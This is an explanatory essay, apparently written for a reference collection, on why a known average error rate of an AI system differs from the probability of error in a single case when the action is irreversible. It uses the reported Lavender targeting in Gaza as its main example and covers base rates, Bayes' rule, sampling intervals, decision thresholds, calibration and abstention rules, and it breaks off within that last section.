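# Acting on an AI system's recommendation when the average error rate is known and the action cannot be undone

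## What an average error rate says about a single case

A system's average error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong across a set of cases. An institution that takes recommendations from an AI system often knows this rate from a test or an audit, which might show that the system is wrong one time in ten. The institution usually doesn't know the case probability, which is the probability that the output is right in a particular case, given what the institution knows about that case. Not knowing it matters a great deal when the recommended action is a killing, an execution or the withdrawal of life support, but hardly matters for a spam filter, because its mistakes do little harm and the user can correct them.

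### The reported use of Lavender

A much-discussed example comes from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli army used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The report relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people.

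About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked. The staff found that the system was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then gave general approval to act on the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the army assumed that the armed wings had no women. Another source told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically" and that even without certainty about a particular target, "you know that statistically it's fine".

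The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In an explanation of its data technologies last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references intelligence the army already holds. The IDF says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that a person's presence in it cannot by itself make them a target. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides on the strike, with a separate assessment of expected civilian harm each time. The IDF also told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

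Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, noted that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. There is some evidence against the description of the tool that the IDF gave the Guardian. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people by their likely association with a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or a closely related system. However, the presentation is not evidence of how long anyone spent on a target in the autumn of 2023.

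In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott tries to reconcile the two sides by reading the IDF as describing the tools' purpose and intended procedure, and the officers as describing how people used them in the first weeks of the war. Elliott also notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that reporting from unnamed sources calls for extreme caution, and that the same facts fit an army that takes the law seriously and uses technology to follow it better. More testimony has since come out in Abraham and Szor's film *‘NAZA’* (2026), which draws on 24 Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). They too are anonymous, and the IDF called the film's picture of its targeting "distorted, misleading and disingenuous",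 as Kampmark (2026) reports in *The language of extermination*.

The sample, the general approval and the 20 seconds are still known only from testimony. But the officers' account of the army's reasoning is clear enough to examine. In that account, staff measure an error rate on a sample, find it tolerable, and from then on apply it to each marked person. The 10 percent figure leaves at least three questions open: which people it describes, how precisely the sample measured it, and how unevenly the errors are distributed.

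### Which set of cases the rate describes

A system that tests for a condition can flag someone who does not have it or miss someone who does. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, and its false positive rate is the share of that same group whom it flags. The base rate is the share of people examined who have the condition.

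A hypothetical system with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 90 percent examines 100,000 people at a base rate of 2 percent, a realistic figure for Gaza. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that an internal army database listed 47,653 active members of the two armed wings, in a population of about 2.3 million. The army later called the article's figures incorrect, and the journalists could not verify the captured documents behind the list. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) cites a pre-war estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas's military wing alone, which would be a little over 1 percent of the population.

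The results fit in a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Does not have it | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

The system misses 200 people who have the condition and wrongly flags 9,800 who don't, so it makes 10,000 errors and its average error rate over everyone examined is 10 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged people who really have the condition, is 1,800 / 11,600, or about 15 percent. Precision is this low because people without the condition outnumber people with it by 49 to 1, so the tenth of the larger group that is wrongly flagged far outnumbers the nine tenths of the smaller group that is correctly flagged. The choice of whom to examine therefore matters as much as the quality of the system. If the institution could identify beforehand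 a quarter of the population that included all 2,000 people with the condition, and the system examined only that quarter, the base rate would be 8 percent and the precision 44 percent.

This probably doesn't undo the reported 90 percent for Lavender, if Abraham describes the check correctly. A sample of people whom the system had already marked measures precision directly, so the result already reflects the base rate. The Guardian, which had the same officers' testimony, writes more loosely that the unit sampled the system's "predictions", which could include people it had not marked. Including them could greatly inflate the figure. Over the whole population of Gaza, a system that marked nobody would be right for about 98 percent of people, and one that marked 37,000 people, all wrongly, would still be right for roughly 96 percent. "90 percent accurate" therefore can't be interpreted without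 knowing which set of people the figure covers.

The 90 percent figure also depends on what counted as correct. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which one officer called a vague boundary because it was unclear whether it included someone who helped without a salary or someone who had left. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers. A looser definition of an operative counts some errors as successes without making the people identified any more likely to be fighters. The rate also leaves out everyone else in the building, so a strike on a correctly identified man counts as a success whoever else it kills. Officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, which conflicts with the IDF's statement that it assesses every strike individually.

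### Bayes' rule, and what a second look adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same 15 percent in a form that is easier to extend. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up among people with the condition, divided by how often it turns up among people without it. For a flag from the hypothetical system, it is 90 percent divided by 10 percent, or 9. The odds that a person has the condition are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, before the flag. After the flag they are 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9 / (9 + 49), or about 15 percent.

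Raising the probability for such a person to 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 441. A second source as good as the first would raise the odds to 81 to 49, a probability of 62 percent, and a third would raise the probability to about 94 percent. Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the sources err independently, so an analyst who rereads the phone records that produced the flag does not gain a second source.

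The same formula can be used to estimate how much human review adds. If the IDF's description is right, an analyst examines each person afresh with other intelligence, and the likelihood ratio of that examination could be large. If the officers' description is right, the reviewer mostly just listened for a man's voice. Suppose that staff measured the 90 percent without that check, that all real members are men, and that half of the wrongly marked people are women. A male voice then doubles the odds from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, which raises the probability from 90 to about 95 percent. If nearly all the wrongly marked people are men, the check barely changes the odds. This seems closer to the testimony, since one officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had passed on a phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe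 out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that a signature given in seconds "tells us remarkably little about who is being killed". This is correct as a statement about evidence, provided that the review consisted only of those seconds.

### How well a sample measures the rate

An error rate from a sample is an estimate. The officers spoke of a sample of several hundred people. If it was 300 people and the staff found 30 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate, calculated by the Wilson method, is about 7 to 14 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. On a list of 37,000 people, this range corresponds to between about 2,600 and 5,100 wrong names.

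Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many checks. The interval is also much wider for a small group within the sample. If 30 of the 300 were men who share a name with a known operative, and 3 of those 30 were errors, the estimated error rate for that group would again be 10 percent, but with an interval from about 3 to 26 percent.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is reliable only if the checkers judged correctly and later cases resemble those in the sample. The second condition is doubtful here because officers said that the definition of an operative and the cut-off score both changed during the war.

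### How the errors are spread

Individual cases can carry very different risks of error even when the average is measured perfectly. If half the people on a list have a 2 percent chance of being there wrongly and the other half have an 18 percent chance, the average error rate is 10 percent, but that isn't the true figure for anyone on the list. An institution that cannot tell the two groups apart has no better number to use than 10 percent, but one that could tell them apart and doesn't look is ignoring a nine-fold difference in risk.

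The testimony about Lavender suggests that its errors clustered. Officers said the system tended to mark police and civil defence workers by mistake because their communication patterns looked like those of militants. They said it also marked militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. Someone who fits one of these descriptions has a lower case probability than the average for the list, and a reviewer might sometimes have noticed this from a short look at the file.

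A score for each person can solve the problem only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match frequencies, so that of the cases given 90 percent, 90 percent turn out as predicted. A score from 1 to 100 need not be a probability. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start from a small number of confirmed militants, measure how closely everyone else's data resembles theirs, and convert the resemblance into a score. A score of 80 can't be read as an 80 percent chance of membership until someone has checked what share of the people with that score are members. Human Rights Watch adds that most of the data in such a method is unconfirmed, so there may be little to check against.

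Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. If the base rate is 2 percent, a system that gives every resident of Gaza a 2 percent chance is calibrated but useless. A system that gives everyone on the half-and-half list above a 90 percent chance is also calibrated.

### The average case and the case at the cut-off

Somebody has to decide how high a score is high enough. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham quotes, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre said of a similar tool, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Suppose that a higher score really does go with a higher chance of membership. The precision of the list is then the average of the case probabilities of everyone above the cut-off, and the person exactly at the cut-off has the lowest probability of them all. That person is more doubtful than the average unless everyone on the list is equally doubtful. Some invented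 figures for a list of 37,000 show how large the gap can be:

| Place on the list | People | Correctly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |
| Second 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Third 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,900 | 89% |
| Last 7,000 | 7,000 | 5,110 | 73% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 33,310 | 90% |

Suppose the institution now lowers the cut-off and adds 5,000 people, of whom 55 percent are members. The precision of the whole list falls only from 90 to 86 percent, but the decision was about the 5,000, and the system is wrong about nearly half of them. An audit of the whole list would not show this, because it averages them with the more accurate cases at the top.

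One officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of an operative included police and civil defence personnel. If so, the 90 percent found in the sample can't be assumed to hold for the people these later changes added. RUSI's commentary similarly notes that with a good system, a high cut-off reduces deaths from misidentification, while a low cut-off in the same software could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

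### When the action cannot be undone

An action is irreversible if nobody can repair its main harm when it turns out to be a mistake. A bank that wrongly freezes an account can unfreeze it and pay compensation, so its fraud detector's error rate includes mistakes the bank can still correct. If 37,000 people are killed on the recommendations of a system with a 10 percent error rate, 3,700 of them are killed by mistake, and no appeal can reduce that number.

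Irreversibility also gives waiting an advantage over acting, because an institution that waits can often still act later, with better evidence, while one that has acted cannot go back. But waiting can do permanent harm too. A militant left alive may kill someone, and a patient kept on life support may suffer for weeks with no prospect of recovery. One of the officers defended the use of Lavender on roughly these grounds, saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every target and that one accepts the margin of error. The permanence of a mistake is therefore not enough by itself to justify waiting, but it makes the difference between the average error rate and the case probability much more harmful to ignore.

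There are four main positions on what an institution should do. The first is that it should act when the probability for that case passes a threshold set by weighing the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of wrongly failing to act. The second is that it should act only on the system's highest-confidence recommendations and leave the other cases to a person or another procedure. The third is that the operator who receives the system's output should be told how uncertain the particular case is and then decide. The fourth is that an error rate, however low, can never on its own justify an irreversible act against one person.

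## The first position: act when the probability passes a threshold set by the costs

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard method is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. People who apply this method to an irreversible action accept that the institution will sometimes act wrongly. They point out that holding back will sometimes be wrong too, and that how sure the institution needs to be depends on how bad each mistake is.

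### The formula and Blackstone's ratio

Suppose that a system has flagged someone, and let p be the case probability, here the probability that the person really has the condition. B is the benefit of acting if they have it, and H is the harm of acting if they don't, each compared with not acting. Acting has the higher expected utility if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving this for p gives the decision threshold, p*:

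p* = H / (H + B)

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the institution doesn't have to express either in money. If acting wrongly does ten times as much harm as acting rightly does good, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909. If it does a thousand times as much, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or 0.999.

Meteorologists had a version of this rule long before lawyers did. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces it to Angstrom in 1922 and to Thompson and Brier in 1955. In their version, a precaution costs C whether or not it is needed, and going without it when it is needed costs L, so the precaution is worth taking when p is above C/L. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) recounts how the legal scholars Kaplan and Cullison independently applied the same reasoning to criminal trials in the late 1960s. They started from the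 eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent ...". Kaplan took this to mean that a false conviction is ten times worse than a false acquittal, and arrived at a standard of proof of 91 percent.

Other authorities have preferred other numbers. Volokh (1997), in *n Guilty Men*, a half-joking history of the ratio, collected a great many of them. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula if the number of guilty people is read as the ratio of H to B:

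| Who proposed it | Guilty people per innocent person | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Hale, 17th century, for execution | 5 | 0.833 |
| William Blackstone, 1760s | 10 | 0.909 |
| John Fortescue, 1471, for execution | 20 | 0.952 |
| Benjamin Franklin | 100 | 0.990 |
| Moses Maimonides, 12th century, for execution | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Whether the formula favours the innocent depends on the costs assigned to each error. Volokh also quotes Feliks Dzerzhinsky, founder of the Soviet secret police, who thought it better to execute ten innocent men than to leave one guilty man alive. That ratio gives a threshold of 0.091.

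The 90 percent precision that officers reported for Lavender corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, just short of Blackstone's 10 to 1. An army that accepted Blackstone's ratio for killings and knew only the list's average precision would therefore not act on the list. If it also knew how the errors were spread, as in the invented breakdown of the 37,000 names given earlier, it would act only on the first 20,000, because precision in the other two groups is below the 91 percent that Blackstone's ratio requires.

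The threshold for conviction reflects how much a wrongful conviction matters compared with a wrongful acquittal. How many of each occur depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent. In *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, DeKay (1996) pointed out that, contrary to a common assumption, a 91 percent threshold does not produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. If a court using that threshold tries 1,000 defendants, each with a 95 percent probability of guilt, it convicts all of them. The result is about 50 wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals.

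### What H and B have to include

Blackstone compared only the two errors, but the value of correct outcomes also affects H and B, because each is a difference between acting and not acting. Jellema gives an example from the legal scholar Lillquist, who assigned 0 to acquitting an innocent person, 1 to convicting a guilty one, −1 to acquitting a guilty one and −10 to convicting an innocent one. The false conviction is still ten times as bad as the false acquittal, but H is 0 − (−10) = 10 and B is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the threshold is 10/12, or 83 percent. Laudan and Saunders compared several proposals that all kept the ten-to-one ratio but valued correct verdicts differently, and the resulting thresholds ranged from 55 to 95 percent, so the ratio alone is not enough to set a standard.

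A strike on a building also harms people whom nobody suspects. If k is the harm to bystanders, it occurs whether or not the target was correctly identified, so it increases H by k and reduces B by k. The threshold becomes

p* = (H + k) / (H + B)

With H = 100 and B = 10, bystander harm of 5 raises the threshold from 0.909 to 0.955, and bystander harm of 10 raises it to 1. If bystander harm is greater than 10, the strike is wrong even when the target's identity is certain, so a more accurate system would not make it right.

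H and B also vary from case to case. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. The variation can be large even within one condition. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) calculated thresholds for acting on a system that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The threshold fell from 0.381 to 0.218 as the assumed risk of stroke rose from 2.5 to 5.5 percent. An institution that uses one cut-off for everyone is too cautious in some cases and too quick to act in others, unless the stakes are the same in every case.

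The kind of mistake can also matter. Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, argue that a 6 percent chance that a job applicant sexually harasses students can be enough reason not to hire them as a teacher, if there are other applicants and the rejection is private. They also imagine an applicant called Ralph Bizzle, a name shared by 17 teachers in the country, one of whom was once convicted of child molestation. The probability is again about 6 percent, but they hesitate to act on it because an applicant who merely shares a name has done nothing even slightly wrong. They suggest a higher threshold when the doubt is about identity. The men whom Lavender reportedly marked because they shared an operative's name, or had an operative's old phone, are in the same position as Bizzle.

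Caution about extreme outcomes can move a threshold in either direction. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) examined the liability costs of a system that reads mammograms. A missed cancer cost about 10 times as much as a false alarm on average, but 82 times as much in the worst scenarios. Using the worst scenarios instead of the average lowers the threshold for flagging a scan from about 9 percent to 1.2 percent. An army that worried most about the worst case would set a higher threshold if that case were killing a family by mistake, and a lower one if it were an attack by someone the army had let go.

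### Testing first and keeping the option open

The formula so far compares acting now with never acting. Often the institution can also look for more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and otherwise test and follow the result.

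A numerical example shows how much this can change. Let B = 10 and H = 100, so that the simple threshold is 0.909, and suppose that a check costs 2 and always reveals the truth. At p = 0.97:

- Acting now is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7.
- Checking first is worth 0.97 × 10 − 2 = 7.7, because the institution then acts only on the people who really have the condition.

Checking is better, even though 0.97 is well above 0.909. Acting at once is better only when the expected harm that a check would prevent, (1 − p) × 100, is less than the check's cost of 2, which happens when p is above 0.98. The check also isn't worth its cost when p × 10 is less than 2, so when p is below 0.2 the institution should neither check nor act. The single threshold therefore becomes a range, from 0.2 to 0.98, in which the institution should check.

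Real checks make mistakes, which narrows the range of probabilities where checking is worthwhile. Suppose a check has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent and its errors are independent of the system's. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 9, and a negative result divides them by 9. The institution needs odds of 10 to 1 to act, so the result can change its decision only if the odds beforehand are between 10/9 to 1 and 90 to 1, which means a probability between 0.53 and 0.989. If the check also costs 2, the range shrinks to between 0.63 and 0.967. At p = 0.97, checking is now worth 6.4, slightly less than the 6.7 from acting at once. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formulas.

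Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard thresholds lead to too little testing. They are calculated as if every test result were either positive or negative, but many tests give results on a scale, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. The same should apply to a second AI system that produces a score, so the ranges above are probably too narrow for such a check.

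The institution can also lose its chance to act by waiting. In the example with the perfect check, if p = 0.97 and there is a 10 percent chance that the target will be gone by the time the check is finished, acting at once and checking first are about equally good. If that chance is higher, acting at once is better. Whether to wait therefore depends heavily on how often the opportunity disappears during a check, which armies and hospitals could record.

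Environmental economists reached a similar result. The OECD credits Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If a government may later learn how much a wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Similarly, Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that an employer who keeps someone on can still dismiss them later, but usually can't rehire them after a dismissal.

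This value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that for a choice between full development and none, the option value cannot be greater than the value of the information. In the example, at p = 0.97, even a free and perfect check is worth only 3, the expected harm of acting wrongly. Irreversibility therefore can't justify unlimited delay. It also can't justify a delay during which nobody examines the case, because the institution would learn nothing.

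### Turning scores into probabilities

This rule requires a probability to compare with the threshold, but many systems produce only a score. An institution can convert scores into calibrated probabilities if it has a set of cases for which it knows the correct answers and which the developers did not use in training. This leaves aside the question of whether a single case has a true probability at all.

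The first step is usually to draw a reliability diagram. An analyst groups the cases by predicted probability, then plots each group's average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of the group that had the condition on the vertical axis. If the system is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the system is overconfident. For example, it might give a group an average probability of 95 percent when only 80 percent of the group have the condition.

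There are several standard ways to correct this. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the known cases,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

where s is the score and a and b are the two numbers that fit best. It works with fairly few cases, but only if the real relationship has roughly that shape. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. It can follow almost any shape, but it needs more data and can be unreliable near the top of the scale if there are few cases there.

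Temperature scaling, a common choice for neural networks, divides the network's raw output by a single number, T, before converting it into a probability. When there are two possible answers, this takes the T-th root of the odds. If T is 2, a stated probability of 99 percent, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes odds of 9.95 to 1, which is just under 91 percent and narrowly fails Blackstone's test.

These corrections change the scores but leave the order of the cases almost unchanged, so they don't make a system any better at separating positive cases from negative ones. They are still very useful, because an institution with calibrated probabilities can change its threshold when the costs change without retraining the system. For example, *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a threshold of 0.8 when false positives are four times as costly as false negatives. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*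 (2025) notes that an institution with one fixed threshold needs to know only which score corresponds to that threshold and whether each case scores above or below it.

Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. Suppose developers calibrate a system on a set in which half the people have the condition, and the army then uses it on a population in which 8 percent do. A score that indicated a 90 percent probability of the condition in the first set indicates only about 44 percent in the second, by the same Bayesian calculation as before. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns more generally that a fixed cost threshold can't guarantee an error rate when the probabilities are overconfident.

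Very high thresholds are also hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a group of cases contains fewer than one error in a thousand, an institution has to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. Anyone who adopts Maimonides' ratio needs that much evidence before relying on a system's "99.9 percent."

The Brier score, a common measure of how good a set of probabilities is, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If a system gives ten people a 90 percent probability of having a condition and nine of them have it, its Brier score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.090. If it gives them 99 percent instead, the score is 0.098. The scores are nearly the same, but with B = 10 and H = 100, an institution that believed the 99 percent would act on all ten people immediately, while one that believed the 90 percent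 would check them first.

### Is the system worth using at this threshold?

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* recommends a different measure for this reason, called net benefit. It comes from decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

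Here n is the number of people examined and p_t is the chosen threshold. The last term uses the ratio of harms implied by the threshold to convert false positives into the same units as true positives. A threshold of 5 percent implies that a missed disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so each false positive cancels 1/19 of a true positive. At Blackstone's threshold, each false positive cancels ten true positives.

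The invented list of 37,000 names shows what the measure adds. Dividing by n doesn't affect which cut-off is best, so the table leaves that step out:

| Act on | True positives | False positives | True positives − 10 × false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 7,800 |
| First 20,000 | 19,300 | 700 | 12,300 |
| First 30,000 | 28,200 | 1,800 | 10,200 |
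| Whole list | 33,310 | 3,690 | −3,590 |

On these figures, acting on the whole list is worse than having no system, even though the list is 90 percent correct. Acting on the first 20,000 names is best. At a ratio of a thousand to one, even the first 10,000 names give a total of 9,800 − 200,000 = −190,200, so the institution should act on nobody.

A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds and compares the system with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which tested ways of screening for opioid misuse, used thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50. For a killing or an execution, the relevant range would start around 0.9, where there are far fewer cases to learn from. Beating the two simple policies is a weak test, so an institution that already has a slower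 procedure, such as a full review by an analyst, should plot that procedure on the same graph.

The calculation depends on correct counts of true and false positives. If an army counts every man it kills as a militant, it records any civilians among them as true positives, and the decision curve overstates the benefit of striking.

### Objections to the ratio

The most obvious objection is that nobody can assign a numerical value to a death. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, states that even in ordinary medicine it is usually impossible to measure the benefit of a correct decision and the harm of a wrong one.

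Decision theorists reply that every cut-off implies a ratio. An institution that acts on a case with probability p, and believes that the consequences justify it, treats H as at most p / (1 − p) times B. If an army strikes the last 7,000 people on the invented list, of whom 73 percent are correctly marked, it behaves as if killing the wrong person were at most 2.7 times as bad as killing the right one is good. For the 5,000 people it could add, of whom 55 percent are correctly marked, the ratio is at most 1.2. Refusing to act implies a ratio too. A post on the economist Steven Landsburg's blog The Big Questions (2010) argues that anyone who won't convict on a 98 percent probability is willing to free 49 guilty people to spare one innocent.

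This is a good reply to an institution that already uses a cut-off, because its officials have accepted trading some lives for others and the only question is whether they know the ratio their cut-off implies. It is less effective against someone who rejects such trades. A juror who won't convict at 98 percent may think that weighing people against each other is the wrong way to decide, rather than that a wrongful conviction is more than 49 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

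Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, made a more technical objection. He first showed how easily ordinary-looking preferences produce an alarmingly low threshold. If convicting the guilty is worth 1, acquitting the innocent 2/3, acquitting the guilty 1/2 and convicting the innocent 0, the threshold is 4/7, or 57 percent. He then argued that these values can't be fixed in advance, because the harm of a wrongful conviction depends on how it came about. Convicting an innocent person whom the jury thought barely 57 percent likely to be guilty is worse than convicting one who seemed certainly guilty. H therefore depends on p, and Tribe suggested that there might then be no single threshold.

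DeKay answered the mathematical part of this. If H falls and B rises linearly as p rises, the expected gain from acting is a quadratic function of p. It is negative at p = 0, where the person is certainly innocent, and positive at p = 1, where they are certainly guilty. A parabola that starts below zero and ends above it crosses zero exactly once in between, so there is still one threshold. Tribe's broader point still holds, since H has to cover the way an institution reaches its decision as well as the result. A killing after 20 seconds of review may be a worse wrong than an equally mistaken killing after a careful investigation, and if so it needs a higher threshold.

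There is more evidence for the objection that nobody agreed to the ratio. Jellema describes a study by Scurich and John, who asked former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists about physical restraints in hospitals. The median patient thought that one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary. The median psychiatrist thought that one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Under the formula, the threshold is 99.3 percent for the median patient and 12.5 percent for the median psychiatrist. Another study asked judges how likely violence should be before a court commits someone to hospital for a short time, and their answers ranged from 1 to 56 percent.

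Even people who agree on the facts may not accept the result of the calculation. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies of when doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. The threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the drugs was around 2 to 3 percent, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50 percent. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to a death they cause than to one they fail to prevent. In a study from Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent, which closed only part of the gap. A decision theorist can call this extra weight a bias that leads to patients' deaths, or can accept it as a legitimate reason to make H larger. The formula doesn't determine which view is right, and when the action is a deliberate killing, the choice between them could matter more than any improvement in the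 system.

Jellema concludes that surveys will not produce an agreed ratio, and proposes going back and forth between values and results. In a worked example about detaining violent offenders, the first set of values gives a threshold of about 10 percent. Jellema finds this far too low and revises the values, which raises the threshold to about 52 percent. This method lets critics see and attack each assumption. But because Jellema revised the values to fit a prior judgement that 10 percent was too low, the calculation does not independently justify the new threshold. It mainly checks that the threshold is consistent with values someone could defend.

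Tribe thought that if anyone used such a model, it should be lawmakers setting a rule for all trials, because a juror who hopes that the accused is guilty may lower the standard without noticing. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that judges decline to define reasonable doubt but readily endorse exact ratios like Blackstone's. The paper proposes that courts calculate a percentage from those ratios and tell juries what it is.

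When nobody sets the threshold openly, the people who build or run the system set it. Jellema cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, whose developers treated underestimating a person's risk as a more serious error than overestimating it and adjusted the tool accordingly. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" can't tell that someone has already weighed the two errors. Lavender is a plainer example. According to the officers' account, its threshold was lower on days without enough targets. Under the decision theorists' rule, this was a mistake unless something else had changed, because a shortage of targets doesn't reduce the harm of killing the wrong person or increase the benefit of killing the right one.

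## The second position: act only on the cases the system is surest of

Officials who can't agree on how much worse a wrongful killing is than a missed one have no ratio for calculating a decision threshold. They may still agree to cap mistakes at one in a hundred of the people they act against. The patients and psychiatrists whose ratios for physical restraints differed by a factor of nearly a thousand might accept the same cap. Under the second position, the system abstains (gives no recommendation) when it is too uncertain about a case. The institution sets the cut-off for uncertainty so that the error rate among the remaining cases stays within the cap. It either passes the cases without a recommendation to a person or another procedure, which engineers call deferral, or does nothing about them.

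Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, preferred a cap because it is often hard to put meaningful numbers on the harms. Their example was a self-driving system that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. A cap is also easier to audit than a ratio of harms, at least when someone can find out afterwards which actions were mistakes.

### Chow's reject rule

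The idea began with machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow studied in 1957 when such a machine should refuse to name a character, and in 1970 described the trade-off between errors and refusals. Chow's rule still contains a price, because it compares the cost of abstaining with the cost of a mistake. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it in general form:

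1. For each possible answer, calculate the expected loss, given what the system knows about the case.
2. Pick the answer with the lowest expected loss, and call that loss r.
3. Give the answer if r is below the cost of abstaining, ε, and abstain if r is above it.

If every error carries a loss of 1 and a correct answer carries none, r is the probability that the most likely answer is wrong. If an analyst's review carries a twentieth of the loss of an error, then ε = 0.05, and the system answers only when its most likely answer has a probability above 95 percent. When the question is whether someone is a militant, the system answers yes if the probability that he is one is above 95 percent, answers no if it is below 5 percent, and abstains in between, much as Pauker and Kassirer's doctor orders a test when the probability of disease is between two thresholds.

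*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors. It proposed separate cut-offs for different answers.

### Coverage and selective risk

Later researchers dropped the price and described a system that abstains by two quantities:

coverage = recommendations given / all cases

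selective risk = wrong recommendations / recommendations given

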